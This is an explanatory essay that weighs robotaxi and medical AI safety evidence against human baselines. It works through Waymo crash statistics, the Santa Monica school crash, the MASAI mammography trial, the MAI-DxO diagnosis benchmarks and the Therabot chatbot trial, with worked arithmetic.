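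The case for holding robotaxis to the standard of a professional driver is that they carry paying passengers. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), an essay by a supporter of driving automation, notes that people judge a bus driver who hits a student more severely than an ordinary motorist who does the same. The essay is sympathetic to the professional standard but finds several problems with it. Two good professionals may pass the same row of parked cars at different speeds. Courts usually work out what was reasonable after something has gone wrong, whereas engineers have to write the car's instructions beforehand. If regulators define caution only in hindsight, they can blame the software for every crash, because the car could always have gone slower.

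Changing Lanes answers that aviation and medicine also judge discretion after the event, and have developed professional norms that keep those judgments from being arbitrary. That seems right, though it took both fields a long time. Another complaint is that investigators can inspect what a computer perceived, and so ask more of it than of a bus driver. The essay reasonably gives this little weight, because investigators would inspect what the bus driver perceived too if they could.

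A fleet can also fail a professional standard and still save lives, if most of its passengers would otherwise have driven themselves.

### The best feasible alternative

The best alternative to a self-driving car may be automatic braking in ordinary cars, a lower speed limit or a bus, rather than a different driver. For medical software, it may be a clinic with more staff, though in some places the realistic alternative is no care. Comparing AI with the best alternative suits a government deciding where to spend its money and effort, but it can mislead if nobody is going to fund that alternative.

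Koopman notes that public transport is safer per passenger-mile than cars, and that cheap automated rides could increase total driving. He would therefore track deaths per head of population as well as deaths per mile. Waymo's *Advancing Vision Zero* (2025) lists obeying speed limits, wearing seatbelts and driving the safest vehicles among the most effective safety measures, none of which requires a computer driver. A city could get some of the same benefit by fitting speed limiters to the cars people already drive, so it is fairer to compare robotaxis with cars that have limiters than with cars as they are now.

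### The Santa Monica crash

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger at an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and turned onto the next street. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last of five cars queuing in the opposite lane, crossed quickly between two of them and stepped into the Waymo's path. The Waymo hit her and she fell, then got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. This account comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the preliminary findings of the federal crash investigators.

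According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before it hit the girl, while a "fully attentive human driver" would have hit her at about 14. The company said the difference demonstrated its safety benefit. Changing Lanes thinks the claim about the human driver is almost certainly true, and an average driver, who might have been looking at a phone, would probably have done worse still. Video of the crash would make the estimate easier for outsiders to judge. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, told Axios in *Robot vs. human* (2026) that Waymo should share its video to show, among other things, what the girl was doing before she emerged.

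Koopman (2026), in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objects that such models start timing the driver's response when the child appears. A careful driver would have seen a school at drop-off time and already slowed down. Koopman told Axios that older drivers have slower reflexes than young ones but much better safety records.

Waymo's own figures allow a rough estimate of how much driving more slowly would have helped. Steady braking over a fixed distance reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount. The square root of that amount is the highest speed from which the car would have stopped in time.

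Waymo's car: 17² − 6² = 253, and √253 ≈ 16 mph

Attentive human: 17² − 14² = 93, and √93 ≈ 10 mph

If the girl had stepped out the same distance ahead, a human already down to 10 mph would have stopped at about the point where she was. The computer, braking from 17 mph, hit her despite its faster reactions, but it would have stopped in time from 15 mph. This estimate is slightly harsh on slower drivers, who cover less ground before they brake. On these figures, the computer's faster reactions let it drive about 6 mph faster than a human and still stop in the same distance.

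Investigators will have to consider whether a careful driver would have been going at 10 or 15 mph, and the evidence so far is mixed. The car was driving well below the 25-mph limit where it hit her. But the spot was only about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph zone, a distance that a car at 17 mph covers in under two seconds, and the NTSB's preliminary account does not give the car's speed inside that zone. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened a separate investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. The NTSB's preliminary findings leave the probable cause open and do not clear the car of reckless behaviour, although Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* reported that the NTSB had done so.

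On Waymo's figures, the car did better than an attentive driver would have, but it may still prove worse than a careful one. The best feasible alternative here might be to extend the 15-mph zone by a block. By the same calculation, Waymo's car would then have stopped in time, while an attentive human would still have hit the girl at about 11 mph.

### Does a higher bar keep worse drivers on the road?

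If a regulator keeps a safer-than-average system off the road, the miles it would have driven are driven instead by people who may be drunk or tired. Changing Lanes treats this as the hardest objection to a professional standard to dismiss. In the regulator's city, the fleet at 0.6 deaths per unit saves four lives a year compared with the average driver. If she waits for a fleet as safe as the city's professional taxi drivers, at 0.4, she gives up those four lives each year she waits. The better fleet would then save two more lives a year than the first, so each year of delay would take two years to make up.

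Changing Lanes replies that the objection would justify deploying any system that beat the average, however it behaved around children. Someone who defends the average as the standard could accept that conclusion. A better reply is that a higher standard need not cause much delay. If the regulator licenses the fleet now on condition that it slows to 10 mph outside schools at drop-off time, some passengers will arrive a minute late and hardly any will go back to driving. The objection is therefore a strong argument against refusing a licence, but not against attaching a condition that the developer can meet straight away.

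Changing Lanes similarly proposes fixed rules for places where the danger is obvious, such as school zones and construction sites, and full disclosure after incidents everywhere else. Regulators would also say in advance that a bad outcome does not by itself prove fault. Changing Lanes warns that without that promise, companies may keep their cars out of difficult places. Koopman suggests that Waymo arguably should have avoided school drop-offs because it was already in trouble over its cars passing stopped school buses. But a parent who can't send a child to school by robotaxi may drive there instead, adding another human driver to the same street. A regulator considering a ban on robotaxi drop-offs would need to estimate how many parents would drive instead, and how fast they drive past the school.

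## Are driverless cars safer than human drivers?

Per mile, Waymo's driverless cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes on city streets than the average human driver. Two analyses that treat the crash data quite differently both support this. The evidence about deaths is much weaker, and there is hardly any public evidence about other companies' cars.

### Waymo's count

Waymo's latest figures, announced in September 2026, cover the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver by the end of June in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Compared with average human drivers covering the same distance, the cars had 95 percent fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 82 percent fewer that injured anyone and 82 percent fewer that set off an airbag. They also had 93 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86 percent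 fewer involving cyclists. The figures include crashes regardless of who caused them.

The figure for serious crashes is easy to rebuild. Human drivers in these cities have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles.

271.3 × 0.21 ≈ 57 expected

Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes than expected, and its unrounded percentages imply that three happened, one in the Phoenix area and two around San Francisco. With so few crashes, luck could account for some of the gap. But at the usual 95 percent confidence level, three crashes are compatible with a long-run average of at most about nine over this distance, still 85 percent below the human figure.

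The next release may look slightly worse. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* describes a July crash in Los Angeles in which a car hit a pedestrian, crossed the centre line and struck a Waymo. The pedestrian was seriously hurt, so the crash counts towards Waymo's total even though the Waymo never touched her. The Machine Record also lists a serious crash in Los Angeles in September, and its October entry describes one in Atlanta. If the police reports confirm all three injuries as serious, Waymo's total will have doubled in four months. Human drivers would have had about 14 such crashes over the distance the fleet probably drove in those months.

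Crashes that cause injuries are common enough that chance has little effect on the comparison. Waymo's cars had about 180, compared with about 1,020 expected for human drivers. Waymo concludes that "at least 841 people" avoided injuries, which assumes at least one injured person per crash and depends on the accuracy of the 1,020 estimate.

### Making the crash records comparable

Robotaxi companies and human drivers report crashes under different rules. Until June 2025, a federal order required the companies to report any physical contact. People generally have to report a crash only if it injures someone or does more than about $1,000 of damage, and they often don't report even those. Leaving aside collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41 percent of the collisions Waymo has reported changed no vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mph. Comparing raw crash counts would therefore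 make robotaxis look much worse than they are, so Waymo concentrates on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag.

Waymo's correction for unreported injury crashes has a modest effect on its advantage over human drivers. With the correction, the human rate is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 82 percent lower. Without it, the human rate falls to about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage shrinks to 74 percent. Leaving the correction out would be unfair to Waymo, since its rate includes minor injuries that a human driver might never have reported. But the correction relies on a national estimate, which Waymo acknowledges may not fit every city.

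A fair comparison also counts crashed vehicles per mile for both robotaxis and human drivers. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, they have had one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles. If a robotaxi travels 100 miles and collides with a car from outside its fleet, the company records one crash in 100 miles. That rate is twice as high, although the robotaxi crashed exactly as often as each human driver. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, so comparing Waymo's rate with the national number of crashes per mile makes human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

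Waymo's injury crash rate would still be lower than the human rate if both of these choices were wrong. Dividing the uncorrected human rate by 1.8, the average number of vehicles in a crash, gives 1.42 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 53 percent lower.

Waymo's use of newer cars seems to explain little of the difference. In a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, Waymo's injury claims were 92 percent lower than for human drivers in general and 90 percent lower than for people driving 2018 to 2021 models.

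Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, which lowers the injury rate without any better driving. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82 percent. That is a good answer on driving skill, but if half the miles are empty, the fleet drives two miles for every passenger mile, and its injury rate per passenger mile doubles to 1.34. This is still 64 percent below the rate for human drivers, who don't send their own cars out empty, although taxi drivers also travel without passengers.

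Waymo says its cars would have to increase total driving by more than 80 percent before they caused a net rise in crashes. That figure understates its result, because at these rates the fleet could drive more than five miles for each human mile it replaced before injury crashes rose.

### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with federal regulators between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, incidents in which a person was driving, events that weren't really crashes, such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a car, and two reports with too little information, which left 736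 crashes.

The three researchers read the companies' descriptions of these crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors and a well-known brand. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymos without a driver. Waymo's driverless cars had driven about 50 million miles by then.

Waymo: 64 ÷ 50 = 1.28 per million miles

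Human drivers in the same urban areas: 4.06 per million miles

Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower. The researchers' judgements about which crashes were serious enough to count were subjective, but the result doesn't depend much on them. The researchers classed 39 of the 64 Waymo crashes they counted as only "maybe", and without those Waymo's rate would have been 88 percent lower. They also dismissed 308 driverless Waymo incidents as too minor to report, and would have to have been wrong about 139 of those, or 45 percent, for Waymo's rate to match that of human drivers.

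The study relies more on Waymo's data than on Waymo's methods. Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the crash descriptions, some of which it had partly blacked out. Federal regulators can act against a company that misreports, as they did with Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a woman about 20 feet after another vehicle threw her into its path, and Cruise failed to report the crash fully.

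### Why San Francisco looks different

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives results for each city, and two of them seem to conflict with Waymo's. In San Francisco, IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 35 percent lower than human drivers', while Waymo claims a 90 percent reduction in injury crashes there. Most of the gap arises because the IIHS figure covers all crashes, while Waymo's covers only those that caused injuries.

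| San Francisco comparison | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's rate is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| **IIHS, all reportable crashes, to 2024** | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% |
| **IIHS, injury crashes, to 2024** | 0.31 | 1.28 | 76% |
| **Waymo, injury crashes, to June 2026** | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |

For injuries alone, the reductions are 76 and 90 percent. The IIHS figure is based on only five injury crashes in 16 million miles, so the true reduction could be 90 percent.

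The human rates differ much more, with Waymo's estimate over five times as high. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and geography probably explains much of the rest. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, whereas Waymo gives most weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and denser areas generally have more crashes. Waymo's choice is closer to the right comparison, because people driving in the suburbs aren't making the trips that the taxis would replace. But an adjustment this large needs checking by outsiders, and Waymo publishes the local crash counts and mileages they would need. Waymo's newer injury crash rate of 0.67 is still 48 percent lower than the IIHS human rate for the whole area, even without correcting that rate for unreported crashes.

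The IIHS study found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4 percent higher than human drivers'. This figure is based on two crashes in about 555,000 miles; human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate would have been 48 percent lower than human drivers'. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes there.

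Crashes with cyclists were another apparent exception. Waymo's cars had three reportable ones, a rate 19 percent above that of human drivers, but three crashes are too few to draw a firm conclusion from. Waymo's later, larger record includes nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with an expected 65.

### Who hits whom

Neither analysis assigns blame in its main comparison, but the crash reports give some idea of who was at fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In another 24, a vehicle or bicycle hit it from some other direction. The Santa Monica crash was the only one in which a moving Waymo hit someone and might plausibly have been at fault.

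These reports are Waymo's accounts, and a driver who hits a stationary car isn't always the only one who made a mistake. Understanding AI found that Waymo's own errors mostly involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. Waymo's figures fit this pattern. Its injury crashes at intersections are 96 percent below the human rate, but front-to-rear crashes, which now make up about half of its total, are only 48 percent below. Counting crashes regardless of fault is useful because it includes those that happen when a robotaxi brakes for no good reason.

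Waymo's comparison counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo, so it misses crashes that a Waymo helps cause without being touched. On a rainy day in October 2025, a Waymo that wasn't supposed to use freeways drove onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right-hand lane. Just over two minutes later, an SUV pulled out to pass it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. The comparison leaves this crash out because nothing touched the Waymo. Police records also leave out human-driven cars that weren't touched, so the same rule applies to both. But if robotaxis stop in dangerous places more often than people do, the comparison will understate the harm they cause.

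### How many miles does it take to measure deaths?

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it says its cars haven't driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, worked out how far would be enough. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the chance of a death in any one mile was p = 0.0000000109. Suppose a driverless fleet is exactly as deadly. Its chance of completing one mile without a death is 1 − p, and its chance of completing n miles without one is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. For 95 percent confidence that the fleet is safer than that, this chance has to fall to 5 percent:

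(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles required to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. This assumes that nobody dies during the test, and any death would increase the distance required. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20 percent would require data on about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

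Kalra and Paddock were right about testing before release, but Waymo's paid service has grown much faster than test fleets did. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 rides a week, Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* estimated that the company might need 20 years without a death to show that its cars were no worse than the average US driver. By September 2026, Waymo was giving about 357,000 rides a week in California alone. Waymo's 271 million miles are almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's formula.

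However, people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. Humanoid Liability records a fatal crash in San Francisco in January 2025 that involved an empty Waymo. In September 2025, another empty Waymo was slowing to turn right in Tempe, Arizona, and giving way to a pedestrian, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of it. He fell into the road, according to the federal crash report, which Platform Aeronaut reproduces. Another car then ran over him and drove off, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025). The Waymo doesn't seem to have done anything wrong, but a fair comparison has to include this crash because the figures for human drivers also include drivers who did nothing wrong.

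With two fatal crashes, the 3.0 in the formula becomes 6.3, and the distance required rises to about 578 million miles, more than twice what Waymo has driven.

The national death rate is a poor comparator for Waymo, though, because it includes freeways and counts deaths per mile, whereas Waymo's record counts each Waymo in a fatal crash. Driverless Future objects that RAND should have counted fatal crashes rather than deaths, since one crash can kill several people. That change alone would make human drivers look slightly safer. But counting every vehicle involved, as in the two-car example, raises the human rate by more than that change lowers it.

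In the IIHS data, human drivers on ordinary roads in Waymo's first four cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the 271 million miles Waymo's cars have driven. Waymo's cars are known to have been in two. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 6 percent of the time, so the difference falls just short of the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

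This estimate is rough, and it may make Waymo look safer than it is. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of the human drivers' crashes, and crashes on slow roads kill fewer people. If we would expect human drivers to have only four fatal crashes on the streets Waymo uses, a fleet that was only as safe as they are would have two or fewer about 24 percent of the time. The evidence would also be weaker if Waymo had a third fatal crash that isn't in these sources.

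Serious injuries and deaths have many of the same causes, so a fleet with 95 percent fewer serious crashes probably has fewer fatal ones. But fatal crashes may not fall by the same percentage. If Waymo's count includes both fatal crashes, as its definition implies, then two of its three serious crashes killed someone. Two fatal crashes against an expected six would be a reduction of 67 percent, though that figure is very uncertain. Waymo also points to its Chandler simulations, in which its software avoided every fatal crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Those results support the view that the cars will save lives, but they come from the company's own model of how each crash would have gone.

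### Other companies, freeways and snow

Waymo's record is weak evidence about the safety of other companies' cars. US companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, and Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*. The IIHS researchers found 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise, which has since shut down, and 10 involving Amazon's Zoox, but couldn't calculate a rate for either. Understanding AI found that Tesla removes almost all important information from its crash reports, including the description of what happened. The Chinese service Apollo Go had announced more than 118 million driverless miles by February 2026, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data. Only a few crashes in China have received much coverage abroad, including several in Wuhan when the fleet appeared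 to shut down all at once.

Regulators could fix much of this by requiring every company to report its mileage by month and place, as Teoh and colleagues recommend. Until then, a company with a worse safety record than Waymo's can benefit from Waymo's reputation.

Waymo's result is limited to surface streets in places with little snow. Both analyses exclude freeways, where 22 percent of human drivers' crashes in the IIHS study areas took place. Freeways are safer per mile than many city streets, so human drivers would be harder to outperform there, and stopping when the software can't decide how to proceed is much more dangerous in 65 mph traffic. Waymo's cars have been off US freeways since November, so the company will be slow to gather the missing data. Data on driving in snow may come sooner, since in July the company was preparing to run cars without drivers in Denver.

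## How is medical AI compared with doctors and with no care?

Analysts can compare Waymo's cars with human drivers because police record most serious crashes. Nobody keeps a similar record of wrong diagnoses. A patient whose doctor misses an illness may recover anyway, find a better doctor, or die without anyone learning why. Researchers therefore have to search for errors, and their findings depend on where they look.

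### How often doctors are wrong

*Framing diagnostic error* cites U.S. estimates of 40,000 to 4 million cases a year. The best-known figures for emergency departments come from David Newman-Toker and colleagues, who estimated that 5.7 percent of visits involve a diagnostic error and 0.3 percent end in serious preventable harm, such as disability or death. That would mean about 370,000 people seriously harmed each year. But the overall rates are based on three studies from Canada, Spain and Switzerland with a total of 1,758 patients, and 0.3 percent of 1,758 is about five people.

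Estimates of deaths also vary widely. *Factors and impact of physicians’ diagnostic errors in malpractice claims in Japan* cites a figure of 40,000 to 80,000 a year in the US, whereas Newman-Toker's team later estimated about 371,000. The estimates differ partly because researchers have used different methods, including malpractice claims, autopsies, surveys and reviews of medical records, and each misses some cases. Malpractice claims include only mistakes that a patient noticed and sued over, and autopsies leave out patients who survived.

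Record reviews probably come closest to a fair count of diagnostic errors, but their results vary with the setting. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, reviewers found errors in the care of 52 of 347 hospital patients, or 15 percent, and judged that five had suffered major harm. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, a study of English general practices, cites an estimate that errors affect about 5 percent of American adults a year outside hospital. It also cites a British rate of 35.6 cases of avoidable significant harm per 100,000 patients a year in primary care. Diagnostic error accounts for about 60 percent of those cases, or roughly 21.

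How often doctors miss a diagnosis depends even more on the illness than on the setting. According to figures in *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning*, doctors miss 2.2 percent of heart attacks but 62.1 percent of spinal abscesses. A developer could therefore make doctors look very good or very bad by choosing the cases. As with driving, a fair comparison needs similar cases for the AI and the doctors, and the same way of counting errors.

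### Measuring the counterfactual

A randomised trial meets both conditions. Researchers randomly assign patients to care with the AI or to usual care, then count errors the same way in both groups. Because assignment is random, the usual-care group shows what would have happened to the AI group without the AI, apart from chance differences between the groups. Waymo has to estimate this comparison by adjusting police data for roads and neighbourhoods.

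Many trials of medical AI test whether it is not much worse than usual care, rather than whether it is better. That may be enough for a hospital if the software is cheaper or saves doctors' time. In these non-inferiority trials, researchers agree beforehand on a margin, the largest shortfall they will tolerate. The AI passes if the upper confidence limit for the difference in error rates (AI minus usual care) is below that margin.

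In an invented screening trial, each group has 50,000 women and the margin is 0.5 missed cancers per 1,000 women. Doctors working as usual miss 100 cancers, and doctors with the AI miss 95.

Difference: 1.9 − 2.0 = −0.1 per 1,000

Uncertainty at 95 percent confidence: 1.96 × √(95 + 100) ÷ 50,000 ≈ 0.55 per 1,000

Upper limit: −0.1 + 0.55 = 0.45 per 1,000

The upper limit is below 0.5, so the AI passes. With only 10,000 women in each group and the same error rates, the upper limit would be about 1.1 and the AI would fail, because the trial would be too small to rule out a serious shortfall. With a million women in each group, 2,200 missed cancers in the AI group against 2,000 in the other would give a range of 0.07 to 0.33, so the AI would pass even though the trial had shown it to be worse.

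Choosing the margin is therefore a value judgement. A margin of 0.5 per 1,000 allows up to 500 extra missed cancers per million women in exchange for whatever the AI saves. Statisticians can determine whether a system met the margin, but someone else has to decide whether the savings justify the extra missed cancers.

### The MASAI trial

The largest test of this kind is MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast-cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Of 105,934 women, half had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each breast X-ray. For the other half, software scored each X-ray from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist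 read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. They reasonably indicate what screening missed, although some grow so fast that no reader could have seen them earlier.

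| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| **Cancers found at screening** | 338 | 262 |
| **Interval cancers** | 82 (1.55 per 1,000 women) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000 women) |
| **Share of cancers that screening caught** | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| **Share of healthy women correctly cleared** | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| **Radiologists' reading work** | 44% less | Usual amount |

The trial allowed the interval cancer rate to be up to 20 percent higher with AI, or about 0.35 per 1,000 women. The formula from the invented trial gives:

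Difference: 1.55 − 1.76 = −0.21 per 1,000

Upper limit: −0.21 + 0.49 = 0.28 per 1,000

The AI narrowly passed. Interval cancers were 12 percent lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 0.70 fewer per 1,000 women to 0.28 more, so luck could easily explain the reduction credited to AI in AusDoc's headline. The evidence that AI helped radiologists find more cancers at screening is much stronger.

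Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit. Radiologists with AI found 76 more at screening, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed between screenings. Some of the other 65 would presumably have been found at the next screening, so those women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused any trouble, and those women had treatment they didn't need. The AI group had 27 percent fewer interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) of the more aggressive types, which suggests that the software also helped find dangerous tumours, but these subgroups are small. The trial didn't measure whether fewer women died.

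MASAI also tested AI combined with radiologists, since at least one radiologist read every X-ray. The trial is evidence for replacing the second reader on most scans, but it provides little evidence about replacing both. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each scan, so there is usually no second reader to replace. A two-year trial is also too short to show whether radiologists lose skill by relying on the software. Gommers drew a suitably narrow conclusion, quoted by AJMC, that the results could justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads.

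### Simulated patients

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, has produced more striking results, but in a weaker kind of test. In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, it correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians diagnosed 36 percent with textbooks and online references, and 22 percent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians scored 47 percent.

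*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before giving a diagnosis. A second AI model, the "gatekeeper", has the full case file and reveals only what is asked for. If the doctor or AI orders a test that the real patient never had, the gatekeeper generates a plausible result, because replying "not available" would hint that they were on the wrong track. A third model grades the diagnosis, and the researchers add up the price of the tests.

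MAI-DxO runs one language model in five roles: listing likely diseases in ranked order, choosing tests, arguing against the leading diagnosis, objecting to wasteful spending and checking for mistakes. In one case, a hospital patient had drunk hand sanitizer. An ordinary model suspected antibiotics, ordered brain scans and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitizer before ordering anything and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

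This is an improvement on tests that hand the AI a tidy summary and a list of answers. The comparison with doctors is less convincing. Nori and colleagues recruited 21 generalists, mostly in primary care, who spent about 12 minutes on each case and could not look anything up because the answers were online. They got 20 percent right. Allowing references in the later study raised the doctors' score from 22 to 36 percent, which removed almost a quarter of the gap. Real generalists would also refer many of these patients to specialists. Nori and colleagues ask whether it is fairer to compare the AI with one physician or a hospital team. The teams treating the original patients usually did reach a diagnosis eventually, which the journal then published.

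The 2025 version also contained no healthy patients, so it couldn't measure false alarms. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people with headaches, one has a brain tumour. A system that detects 90 percent of tumours will look far better on hard cases than a doctor who detects half. But if the system also flags 5 percent of the people without tumours, and the doctor flags 1 percent, the system will send about 40 more people for needless scans. The emergency cases in the 2026 study are closer to ordinary practice, but they are still simulations, and nobody was treated based on the answers.

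AI's lead was smaller in a study that used the records of real emergency patients. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67 percent of cases, against 55 percent for physicians. The tasks differed between the studies, so the smaller lead doesn't measure how much simulation overstates AI's advantage. The model also worked from text alone, as Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) points out, while a doctor at the bedside can see that a patient is grey and struggling to breathe.

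Scoring only the final diagnosis also leaves out part of a doctor's job. HealthDay (2026) describes a study by Arya Rao and colleagues at Harvard in which language models were good at naming the final diagnosis but poor at listing the possibilities along the way, which doctors need to do so they can rule out the dangerous ones first. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and physicians will assess them independently. This study will address several of these objections, but only a trial that lets the system influence care could show that patients do better.

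### Comparing a device with an older device

A company can sell medical AI in the United States without a trial like MASAI. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, it must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the company must show that it is as safe and effective as the older one.

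The comparison is thus with another product. Software that flags possible strokes on brain scans can pass if it flags them as accurately as an earlier program on a set of stored scans. No one has to check whether hospitals that bought the earlier program saved more stroke patients. The earlier program may itself have been cleared by comparison with an even older product. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, concluded that the procedure could not test safety and effectiveness as long as its standard was equivalence to earlier devices.

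The procedure has a sensible purpose, because no company could run a trial like MASAI for every software update. MASAI began recruiting in 2021 and reported its main result in 2026. If patients had done well with one version in a trial, it would be reasonable to approve the next by showing that it read the same scans at least as accurately, though small permitted losses in accuracy could add up over several versions. The weakness is that some chains of comparison never reach a device with evidence from patients.

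When no suitable older device exists for comparison, the FDA can set fixed targets. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, software that detects eye damage from diabetes without a doctor interpreting the image. The developer had to show that the software caught at least 85 percent of affected patients and cleared at least 82.5 percent of the others, and the software achieved about 87 and 91 percent. An eye specialist might have exceeded these targets, but the software was meant for ordinary clinics, many of whose patients with diabetes never see an eye specialist.

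### Better than nothing?

For those patients, the realistic alternative may be no examination at all. Supporters of medical AI make the same argument about people who can't find a doctor or afford a therapist. If someone will otherwise get no help, the AI only has to do more good than harm, even if it is worse than a professional. King and Nori (2025) begin Microsoft's case for diagnostic AI, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, by citing growing demand for care and unsustainably rising costs.

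The best trial evidence in mental health supports part of this argument. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot built to provide therapy. Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder either to use it for four weeks or to join a waiting list. Among those with depression, scores on a standard questionnaire fell by 6.1 points with the chatbot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. So the chatbot accounted for about 3.5 points of the improvement, and the rest, a little over two fifths, would probably have happened anyway.

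A waiting list is an imperfect substitute for no care. People who expect treatment soon may put off looking for help elsewhere, and everyone in the trial knew which group they were in. Staff also monitored the conversations, stepping in 15 times over concerns about a participant's safety and 13 times to correct inappropriate chatbot responses. The trial therefore tested a specialised chatbot under professional supervision, not a general-purpose chatbot used alone. About 106 people used Therabot, too few to measure rare serious harms. Even if none of them had come to serious harm, the true rate could have been nearly 3 percent.

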